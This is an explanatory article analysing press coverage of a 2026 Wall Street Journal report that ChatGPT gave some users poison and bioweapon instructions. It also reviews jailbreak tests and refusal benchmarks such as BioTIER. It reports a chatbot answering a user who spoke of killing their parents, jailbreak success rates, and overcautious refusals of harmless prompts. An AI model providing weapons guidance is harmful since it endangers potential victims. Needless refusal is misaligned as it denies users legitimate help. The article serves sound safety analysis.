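# The Wall Street Journal's July 2026 report on chatbots that answered questions about biological weapons and poisons

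## Why do AI companies try to stop chatbots from answering some biology questions?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, including biology and chemistry. Their developers train them to refuse a small share of those questions, mainly ones whose answers could help someone make a biological weapon or a poison. On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT such questions. According to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some of them got step-by-step guides, and OpenAI suspended the accounts without reporting to the authorities. Everything here about the Journal's article comes from other outlets' accounts of it, and the outlet is named with each claim.

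AI companies are cautious mainly because a biological attack, though unlikely, could do enormous harm. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes this argument and singles out biological risk because a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper, more standardised laboratory supplies may have removed some of the practical obstacles that used to protect the public. Anthropic also found that, as of July 2025, every safety framework published by leading developers mentioned biological risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several of these developers released models with extra protections that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

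### Pathogens, toxins and chemical poisons

News coverage often groups several kinds of danger together, as in The Decoder's headline, which mentions "poison and bioweapon recipes". A pathogen is a disease-causing agent such as a bacterium or a virus. A toxin is a poison that a living organism produces. Ricin, which comes from a plant, is the toxin that appears most often in criminal cases. Chemical poisons are the broadest group. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm.

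A toxin used in violation of the treaty legally counts as both a chemical and a biological weapon, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the treaty's watchdog, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). But toxins do harm in the way poisons do. They are not infectious and cannot copy themselves, according to OPCW's *Biotoxins* (2023).

A poison harms the people exposed to it, so the amount released roughly limits the number of victims. That limit doesn't apply to a contagious pathogen, because it multiplies inside each patient and spreads to others. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs warns in *Biological weapons* that such diseases would not stop at national borders.

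The strictest protections exist mainly because a chatbot's help with a contagious virus could, in the worst case, contribute to a pandemic. Help with a poison could still contribute to one or more murders. A fact sheet from the National Academies (2004), the American scientific advisory bodies, separates agents that spread from person to person, such as smallpox and Ebola, from agents that sicken only those exposed, such as anthrax and botulinum toxin. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five but did not cause an epidemic. Most toxin plots have done less harm than the plotters hoped. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

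### Why the same knowledge serves medicine and misuse

Dangerous answers are hard to block because dangerous biology overlaps with medicine almost everywhere. Specialists use the term "dual use" for knowledge, materials or equipment with both peaceful and harmful applications. For example, a vaccine researcher wants to know how a virus enters cells and escapes the immune system, and so would someone trying to make the virus more harmful.

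*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, gives examples of both helpful and harmful uses of AI. It uses "biosecurity" to mean preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used AI models trained on proteins to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Other researchers made a drug-discovery program search for toxic molecules instead of medicines. This required no new science, and within hours the program had listed tens of thousands of candidates. The program was a specialised tool, not a chatbot, and making a weapon would take much more than a list of molecules.

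International law deals with the overlap by looking at purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Prohibited biological items are similarly hard to put on a fixed list, because no purely scientific definition of them is possible, according to PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*, part of a UN-backed glossary of hazards. An inspector can visit a site and ask what the material is for, but a chatbot usually has only the user's text, which is poor evidence of purpose.

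Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show how hard it can be to decide which requests to block. In one, a scientist wanted Claude's help with a grant proposal to modify the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus and study traits including its transmissibility. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that such work can have legitimate aims, and that a single biology request can look harmless even when it is part of a dangerous project. The other case concerned research into making bird flu more harmful to mammals. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic had found no concrete instance of a scientist with nefarious intentions, and that the company acknowledged the work might well have been part of beneficial research, such as vaccine development. A company that blocks such requests will therefore sometimes block medical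 research, and often it will not know whether it has.

### Public information, fitted guidance and uplift

The facts that chatbots give are often already in libraries and on the internet, and a common objection to restricting chatbots is that they only repeat this material. The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that protocols relevant to weapons may already be public, but that AI systems can supply more detailed, tailored or accessible information.

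Unlike a book, a chatbot can help someone work out what went wrong. A baker whose loaf comes out flat can describe it to a chatbot, which can ask what the baker did and suggest a cause. A cookbook gives every reader the same recipe, so the baker would have to work out alone whether the yeast or the oven was at fault. Anthropic makes this argument about weapons, saying that the internet is full of contradictory material and that a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck in an unfamiliar procedure. A good enough model might also pass on some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up in the laboratory and that written instructions leave out.

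Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better someone performs a harmful task with a chatbot than with other sources alone. Suppose that 20 of 100 beginners can complete a task with a search engine, and 30 of another 100 can do it with a search engine and a chatbot. The uplift is 10 people in 100, because about 20 would have succeeded without the chatbot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares novices who have chatbots with novices who have only the internet. Testing uplift with real weapons would be unethical, so researchers often use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Results so far look like much greater uplift for work at a computer than for work in a laboratory.

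Uplift also depends on who is asking. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. They say lone actors are still limited by their own skill and equipment, whereas an organised group can pool both. Developers have worried most about beginners. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* that OpenAI calls this danger "novice uplift". The company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it worried more about people copying threats that experts already know well than about people inventing new ones. He also said that a safeguard that worked 99% of the time would not be enough.

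An attacker needs more than information. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that novices still face significant challenges in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. Alexe agrees that AI does not remove these physical constraints, but she thinks it changes the early stage of a plot, because a would-be attacker can now read and plan in a private conversation that investigators find hard to observe.

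### The layers of protection

Developers call their protective measures safeguards, a term that covers everything from model training to account closures. They use several together because they expect each one to miss something.

Developers first train the chatbot itself to refuse certain requests. Separate programs called classifiers then read prompts or answers and flag or block the dangerous ones; Anthropic's check both in real time. Human reviewers look at flagged conversations in context because, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges, automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. If the reviewers find a serious breach of the rules, the company can ban the account.

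The last layer is referral, in which a company reports a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI's stated policy is to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Referral can alert the authorities to a person who has already received an answer and means to use it, whereas a refusal only ends one exchange and a ban only ends a person's use of one company's product.

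A referral is easy to confuse with an incident report, in which a company tells a regulator about a failure or danger in its own system. If a safeguard failed and a chatbot gave answers it should have withheld, an incident report would describe the failure and need not name any user. A single episode could call for one or both. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI "didn't report any incidents to authorities", which could mean either, although the context of suspended accounts suggests referrals. Different laws apply to the two, and they raise different privacy objections.

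### Red-team tests and real use

Much of the public evidence about dangerous answers comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can find the weak points first. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that most expert red-teamers cannot judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous, and that most biologists have little practice at breaking software. OpenAI pairs red-teamers with biologists for its most sophisticated tests.

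Red-team exercises can show that a chatbot is capable of giving a harmful answer under pressure, but not how often ordinary users get one or whether they could use it. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, described one such exercise in his *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). His firm had tested models for Anthropic with several dozen questions, asking each at least ten times because chatbots vary their answers. The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least some of the time. Casagrande cautioned that the exercise alone could not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a search engine or a library would have served as well.

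Records of real use show what people outside the laboratory asked chatbots and what answers they received, which is why the Journal's account drew attention. They are weak evidence of motive, since a student, a novelist and a poisoner might all ask similar questions.

### How the concern reached governments

Casagrande also helped bring the subject to Washington. In early 2023 he briefed officials at the White House, bringing a small box with a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). A chatbot had supplied the recipe. Hiebert (2025), in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, identifies the chatbot as Claude and concludes the demonstration confirmed that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably make a weapon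 of mass destruction.

That overstates what the box proved. Having the ingredients is different from being able to assemble them, and Casagrande had staff with decades of biosecurity expertise. His written statement for a Senate forum on AI in December 2023 was more careful. He was "surprised and dismayed" by what the models knew, but stressed that nobody had run a large enough comparison to measure how much they would help an attacker. He was more troubled by the models' improvement. His team had also tested versions that simulated models from months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse, so he expected the next generation to make fewer of the mistakes that still hindered users.

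Official action followed quickly that year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the issue in Senate testimony. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) recounts that leading companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023, including security testing against risks "such as biosecurity and cybersecurity". A month later the White House science adviser said in an interview published by Fortune that one of her clear concerns was a chatbot being coaxed into explaining how to build a weapon (*White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, 2023). President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for evaluations of whether the technology could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

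By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, former officials told the Washington Post in a story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Donald Trump's administration revoked the 2023 order and cut the team. At times, nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the same story. By August 2026, weeks after the Journal's article, the administration was trying to strengthen its defences again as officials grew more afraid that AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create.

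## What did the Wall Street Journal report?

The Wall Street Journal published its article on 25 July 2026, and outlets in several countries summarised it over the next nine days. Most agree on the main findings. They differ on when people asked the questions, whether those people were testing the chatbot, and whether OpenAI reported any of them.

### The Journal's sources

Gizmodo published one of the fullest summaries in English, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). It lists the Journal's sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, and policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI also commented.

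이 (2026) names one outside expert in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다*, an article in the South Korean technology daily Electronic Times. The expert, Hamza Chaudhry, leads national security policy at the Future of Life Institute, which studies how AI could cause large-scale disasters. He warned about what criminals and terrorist groups might do with chatbots. The findings about ChatGPT's users came from the employees, unnamed people familiar with the matter and OpenAI.

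An employee may have seen some of the conversations without knowing how many others there were. OpenAI has the records and could count the conversations, but it has an interest in how the figures look.

### How many people asked, and about what

Pearl reports that "hundreds" of users worldwide had been detected or were otherwise known to be asking such questions. Another outlet counts hundreds of enquiries instead. The two counts could differ greatly, because one person can send dozens of questions in an evening. Most of the other outlets count users, as Pearl does, so that reading is better supported.

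Either count would leave out users whose questions were never flagged, and it could include people whose questions were innocent.

Pearl and 이 both report that OpenAI told the Journal most of the questions were about poisons. The rest included questions about making disease-causing germs more dangerous. That mix points more towards possible murders than a pandemic. But OpenAI is the only source for this breakdown, and "most" could mean 55% or 95%. The summaries also don't explain how the company sorted the questions, or whether it counted ricin, the one substance that several outlets name, as a poison or as a biological weapon.

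According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the Journal's sources also described a wider rise in questions about mass violence and said chatbots had offered plausible strategies for large attacks. CybersecAsia gives no figures for this and does not name the chatbots.

### Summer 2025, or since then?

The dates of the exchanges show how long the problem lasted. If every exchange took place in the summer of 2025, OpenAI may have had trouble with one new release and then fixed it. If they continued into 2026, ChatGPT was still giving such answers months later.

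Pearl dates the questions to "last summer". *Άκρως ανησυχητικό δημοσίευμα από τη Wall Street Journal* (2026), from the small Greek news site empisteutiko.gr, likewise describes an investigation based on conversations recorded in summer 2025. But The Decoder wrote that people had been asking "since last summer", and 이 wrote that the questions came after OpenAI improved ChatGPT that summer.

*부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), an article in Segye Ilbo, another South Korean daily, dates a conversation about ricin to early 2026. The questions therefore probably began around summer 2025 and continued at least into early 2026. The conversations that experts later reviewed may all have come from the summer, which would explain the narrower dates, but this is a guess.

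In *ChatGPT учил пользователей создавать биологическое оружие, пишет WSJ*, Захарова (2026) of Russia's state broadcaster gives a third date, February 2026, for when users began asking these questions. This conflicts with all the accounts that mention summer 2025. Захарова may have mistaken the date of one exchange for the date of the first.

CybersecAsia adds that the upgrade prompted a surge in questions. The upgrade was probably GPT-5, the model whose risk rating OpenAI reportedly lowered that autumn. A more capable chatbot might well attract more such questions, but OpenAI might also have become better at noticing them. The summaries don't give enough information to distinguish these explanations, because they omit how many people asked before the upgrade and how closely OpenAI was looking.

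### Were they real users or testers?

The Yeshiva World's *AI WARNING* (2026) differs on who was asking the questions, describing "researchers and users" who tested AI models by trying to draw out dangerous information. If everyone asking had been testing the models in this way, the Journal would have been reporting on something close to red-teaming.

Pearl read the article differently. He noted that the Journal did not fully explain how anyone had detected the questions, but he thought it strongly implied real use, not a planned exercise. The account bans support his reading, because OpenAI would have no obvious reason to ban testers it had hired. The Yeshiva World also refers to AI models in general, while most outlets refer to ChatGPT. It may have confused the ChatGPT users with researchers' separate tests of several chatbots, which CybersecAsia also mentions.

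So these were most likely members of the public using ordinary accounts, though some could have been testing ChatGPT on their own initiative. 이 writes that nobody has confirmed whether they were preparing crimes or trying to see how the AI would react. CybersecAsia raises the same doubt about similar questions put to other companies' chatbots.

### What ChatGPT told them

The Decoder reported that some users received step-by-step guides that employees said even high-school biology students could follow. Pearl adds that ChatGPT reportedly gave its instructions "patiently".

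The comparison with a high-school student changed as it passed between outlets. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian version of an article from the Danish magazine Ingeniøren, refers to an average high-school pupil. Захарова refers to any schoolchild interested in biology. The Greek site attributes a similar judgement to the experts who examined the material, and describes the readers as people without specialist training. The Decoder, 이 and CybersecAsia attribute the comparison to people inside OpenAI, who are therefore the more likely source.

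It was a judgement about how clear the answers were. None of these outlets describes anyone watching a student try to carry out the instructions, and a person can understand instructions without being able to carry them out.

Pearl quotes the Journal as reporting that specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". The Journal attributed this to unnamed "people familiar with the matter", who may not have taken part in the review, so the public has the experts' opinion second-hand.

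*ChatGPT довгий час давав рекомендації щодо створення зброї масового знищення* (2026), an article on the minor Ukrainian site InternetUA, says instead that the Journal itself engaged the experts who did the review. That would strengthen the finding, because the newspaper could then have vouched for the reviewers and their methods. But it is hard to reconcile with the wording Pearl quotes, since the Journal would hardly need unnamed intermediaries to learn what its own experts thought. InternetUA was also working from another website's summary. Pearl's version is safer, although it leaves open who asked for the review.

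CybersecAsia reports that the experts thought some answers could potentially be used in attacks with mass casualties, which goes further than the phrase Pearl quotes, "deadly accurate". Another account says they found some answers precise enough to help someone cause real deaths. The difference in scale matters because most of the questions were about poisons, and an accurate answer about a poison could lead to one person's death without making mass casualties possible. The Journal may have included a stronger statement that Pearl left out, but "deadly accurate" does not amount to a finding about mass casualties.

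Even an accurate answer may not be enough to act on, as Casagrande cautioned in 2023 about his own tests.

### The user who spoke of killing their parents

Several outlets single out a conversation about ricin, which 김 dates to early 2026. A user asked how to make the poison, ChatGPT gave detailed instructions, and the user spoke of wanting to kill their parents. No other user in these accounts is said to have named an intended victim.

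The outlets differ on the order of events. In Digi.no's version, the instructions came before the user voiced the wish. 김 puts the threat before the question and answer, so ChatGPT appears to have helped someone who had already threatened murder. In 이's account, the user mentioned harm to family while asking about a toxic substance.

If the threat came first, ChatGPT answered despite about the plainest warning a user could give. If it came afterwards, ChatGPT had still answered a question it should have refused, but without that warning, and the next step was up to OpenAI's monitoring and human reviewers. Digi.no's version is somewhat better supported, because it is the only one of the three that states the order, and news stories often open with their most striking line wherever it came in the conversation. Neither version shows whether the user meant the threat.

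### The bans and the authorities

The outlets agree that OpenAI banned the users. ChatGPT answered questions it should have refused, and the bans suggest that another safeguard, human or automated, later caught the exchanges. The summaries don't indicate how much later. A ban within minutes might have cut a conversation short, but a ban after several weeks would have left the user plenty of time to save the answer.

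Accounts differ more on whether OpenAI told the authorities. Pearl, 이, CybersecAsia and InternetUA report that it did not. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* reports the same, but it is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and carries a warning not to treat it as the organisation's official view. The Yeshiva World reports only that OpenAI "did not always" report such users to law enforcement, which would mean it had reported some of them.

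Both versions can be true if they describe different groups of people. According to Pearl, OpenAI repeated to the Journal that it refers cases it considers a credible danger, so across all its users it reports some and not others. Digi.no similarly writes that companies routinely ban people who ask such questions but don't necessarily tell the American authorities. The Journal's finding concerned the people who had asked about biological weapons and poisons, and the best-supported reading is that OpenAI reported none of them.

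This reading also helps explain The Decoder's ambiguous phrase about unreported incidents. 이 refers to investigators, and CybersecAsia refers to law enforcement or other authorities. Both describe users not being reported.

Захарова writes that the episode did not alarm law enforcement, which implies that the police knew about the users and were not concerned. This is probably a misreading, since the other outlets report that nobody told the police about them.

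All these outlets were summarising the same article, so their agreement is good evidence of what the Journal wrote but does not independently confirm what OpenAI did.

If OpenAI told nobody about the user who spoke of killing their parents, it presumably either did not notice the threat or did not find it credible. Pearl, Digi.no and 이 give no explanation.

### Why "hundreds asked" does not mean "hundreds were helped"

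Some of the coverage doesn't separate how many people asked from how many got answers. Gizmodo wrote in its headline that hundreds of users asked about bioweapons and poisons, "and It Answered". CybersecAsia wrote in its opening sentence that hundreds of people asked and ChatGPT gave detailed, workable answers. A reader could easily conclude that hundreds of people now have instructions for a weapon.

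The more careful summaries make narrower claims. The Decoder wrote that some users got step-by-step guides, and Digi.no wrote that this happened in several cases. 이 states that people who asked dangerous questions did not all get answers of the same quality. The Yeshiva World reports that many requests were blocked.

ChatGPT's help could lead to harm only if the chatbot gave a detailed, correct answer to a user who wanted to hurt someone and was able to get the materials and do the work. Each of these conditions would rule out some users.

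Everything the outlets reported is consistent with safeguards that mostly worked but occasionally failed badly, and also with safeguards that hardly worked at all. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 400 people asked. ChatGPT might have refused 300 of them, given 80 some general information and given 20 a detailed guide, with experts judging five of those guides accurate. Or it might have refused only 50 people and given 200 a detailed and accurate guide.

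The experts' review cannot settle which is closer to the truth. They judged "some" exchanges deadly accurate, but the summaries do not explain how the exchanges they reviewed were chosen. If employees picked the most worrying ones, the experts would have found a high share of dangerous answers even if such answers were rare overall.

The OECD's entry goes furthest in the other direction, classing the episode as an "incident", the database's category for events in which AI has led to harm, rather than a "hazard", where harm is only possible. The reason given is that the answers were accurate and accessible enough for users potentially to carry out harmful acts. But one would expect potential acts to be classed as a "hazard", and the outlets' accounts describe no attack or victim.

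### What has not been made public

The full exchanges are not public. There is a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an accurate guide to making a poison would give it to many more people than ChatGPT did. But without them, outsiders cannot check the experts' judgement, see whether an answer contained serious mistakes, or tell how much a user already knew.

Counts would be much safer to publish. OpenAI could presumably say how many accounts it banned, and how many of those users had received a detailed answer, without revealing anything useful to a poisoner. The exact number of cases has not been disclosed. Without that number and the total number of such questions ChatGPT received, nobody outside the company can work out how often its safeguards failed.

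The users are also unknown. The summaries describe them as being around the world but do not include their countries, ages or occupations, or whether any had a criminal record or access to a laboratory. OpenAI may know a little more from the rest of each user's conversations, but those would not always show what the person intended, and OpenAI could not see what the person did after it closed their account.

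## Which chatbots were involved, and what have other tests found?

The users OpenAI banned were talking to ChatGPT. The Journal's article also covered several other companies' chatbots, but its evidence about those comes from testers who set out to get forbidden answers, not from members of the public.

People may have put such questions to other chatbots too. A company can see only its own users' conversations, and the Journal's sources happened to know about OpenAI's. There are signs of similar use elsewhere. ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its models from assisting some biological research, although that work may have been legitimate. The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups were already using every major chatbot.

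Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician in 2025 and accused him of trying to make ricin for an attack on behalf of Islamic State. In April 2026, Gabriel J.X. Dance reported in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* that, according to a lead investigator, the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

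### What a range of 8% to 88% can show

Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Its attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.

That headline ties the range to questions about biological weapons, which is probably a mistake. Cisco had published the same range on 27 May, two months before the Journal's article and the same day as SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive says the tests used malicious prompts, which could cover anything from malware to fraud. The Next Web also writes that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but 88% is not known to be any model's success rate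 for such questions.

None of the 15 models resisted completely, since the lowest figure is above zero, and the gap between the lowest and the highest is large. Readers cannot tell from the range alone whether the model behind ChatGPT was nearer 8% or 88%, because 13 of the models could be anywhere in between. Even the full list would not settle which model was safest, because Cisco used two measures that rank the models differently, as SiliconANGLE notes.

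### Which chatbots answered reporters and scientists?

Two press investigations compared chatbots before the Journal's article. Claude and Gemini did well in the first and worse in the second.

In October 2025, NBC News reporters tested one jailbreak, a piece of text that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training. It worked on four OpenAI models, according to NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025). The jailbreak worked in 93% of tests on o4-mini and 49% on GPT-5 mini. Two models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, gave clear instructions in a combined 243 of 250 tests. GPT-5, then ChatGPT's main model, refused all 20 times. The latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, xAI's Grok and Meta's Llama also declined when the reporters used the jailbreak with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

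GPT-5's clean record doesn't show that ChatGPT had become safe by then, because ChatGPT used several models. Users could still choose o4-mini, and the service switched them to GPT-5 mini when they reached a usage limit. Some of the answers in the Journal's article could therefore have come from a model that was much worse at refusing than GPT-5, though nobody has said so publicly. Twenty tests are also few. A model that failed one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of refusing all 20 times.

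NBC News had Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, review only ten of the answers, all about biological weapons and all from gpt-oss-120b. She did not review any answers from ChatGPT. She found that individual steps often seemed correct, but that they appeared to come from different sources and would be unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. The percentages also cover the reporters' harmful questions on other subjects, such as bank fraud.

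Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama had resisted one jailbreak, but a different one might have worked. Six months later, the New York Times published details from more than a dozen conversations that scientists had shared with it, including worrying answers from Claude and Gemini.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied most of the conversations that the Times describes in detail. ChatGPT discussed spreading biological material over a city, Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock farming, and Claude gave a recipe for a new toxin. A scientist in the Midwest, who asked not to be named, shared a long answer from Google's Deep Research tool about making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He said the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have helped someone significantly. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford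 University, described an alarming exchange from a prerelease test of a chatbot. He would not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, a broader check than NBC's. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus and worried more about experienced people.

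OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that Esvelt had used an earlier Gemini model, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the pandemic virus.

The Times found that an older version of Claude, still available to users, discussed a crop disease that the newer version refused to discuss. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said this was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. An older model's answer may therefore be outdated as evidence about the newest model, even though people can still get that answer.

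The transcripts show that all three companies' chatbots had given answers that worried at least one specialist, but they can't show how often this happened. Esvelt has probed chatbots for years, has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants the industry to censor more biology, so he had good reason to pass on the worst answers he had seen. The Times also has an interest in the matter because it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

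The Times also describes a demonstration that Esvelt helped to create, which appears to be the box of test tubes that Casagrande took to the White House in 2023. According to the Times, Esvelt used ChatGPT, whereas Hiebert named Claude. The Times is more likely to be right, because Esvelt put the questions to the chatbot himself.

### How often do models refuse a direct question?

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, measures refusals by giving many models the same questions. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026. After that release, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

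SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. The model scored higher than any human expert on each of four tests of biological knowledge.

The refusal test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts, which 15 specialists wrote by hand (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). Of these, 249 concern catastrophic harm, and a model should refuse them for nearly everyone. Another 149 concern research that could be misused. A model should refuse these for the general public but could answer them under trusted access, meaning looser restrictions for vetted users. The remaining 144 are harmless, although some are close to what a model should refuse. The researchers put every prompt to each model ten times. If the developer's own system had not already blocked the exchange, three other AI models voted on whether the response was a refusal.

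An answer counts as a failure if it contains the substance of what the prompt asked for, even if it is incomplete, wrong or surrounded by warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about a third of the high-risk prompts by this standard. That figure does not measure how many of the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone.

Marshall and colleagues ran the test on 52 models between April and July 2026. They tested one leading model from each of four companies twice, in May and on 2 July. The table shows the share of high-risk prompts that each one refused.

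| Model | Company | May 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini went from last of the four to second within weeks. In May, none of its refusals came from a block outside the model, but by July almost all of them did, so Google had probably added or tightened a classifier. In April, the Times cited a new report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biology questions. That may well have been true at the time, but it no longer matched SecureBio's figures by July.

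Google's claim that its newer models refuse more also fits these results. The Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12% of the high-risk prompts, far fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro did even in May. OpenAI's models have not improved as steadily. GPT-5 refused 73.4%, more than either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But that result comes from 2026, so it doesn't establish how GPT-5 behaved in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI may have had different safeguards around it. SecureBio also tested the models through the interface developers provide for outside software, so an ordinary user of the ChatGPT app might see different results.

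Models from the same company can differ widely in how often they refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the high-risk prompts, the most of any model, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, refused only 41.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic putting its strongest protections on its most capable models. GPT-5 mini refused 46.9%, well below the full-size GPT-5.

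Claude's high scores came with more refusals of harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. Most of its mistaken refusals involved borderline questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro improved, the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

The four top Claude models answered some high-risk prompts that they should have refused. More than 40% of those prompts were about one subject, which the researchers do not name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that subject.

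SecureBio is independent of the companies it tests, though several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development. Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in choosing the prompts or analysing the results.

All four companies have since released newer models, and there is less evidence about those. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that xAI's Grok 4.6 detected malicious intent effectively and did not wrongly refuse any harmless task. That is encouraging, but LatchBio used different tasks, so its result is not directly comparable with Grok's row in the table.

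### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. Anyone with suitable computers can then run this "open-weight" model without going through the developer. OpenAI could ban the ChatGPT users in the Journal's story because their conversations passed through its systems. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no conversations to review or accounts to close. Users can also modify an open-weight model, often bypassing some of its safeguards, as NBC News points out.

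The safeguard that remains when someone downloads an open-weight model is its training to refuse, which was usually weak in SecureBio's tests. Among these models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1% of the high-risk prompts. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 33.4%. An older open-weight model refused only 5.6%, the lowest rate of all 52 models tested, and answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts at least some of the time.

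Marshall and colleagues worry that people refused by one chatbot will try another. Only 10 of the 398 prompts drew consistent refusals from every model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones in capability, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are free to download. I would give closed models' safeguards more weight, because many people will use whichever chatbot they already have.

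 Most of those whom the Journal described seem to have done just that.

Most newer open-weight models seem to be no stricter. In November 2026 the company Reflection ran the same 542 prompts on its own model, Beam, and 12 others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 77.1% for Muse Glimmer, 64.6% for Beam and 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The other ten, including recent models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, refused 35.9% or less. Beam still answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts.

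All 13 models, including those with the weakest refusals, also did well on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. They scored between 48.3% and 61%, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist.

### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

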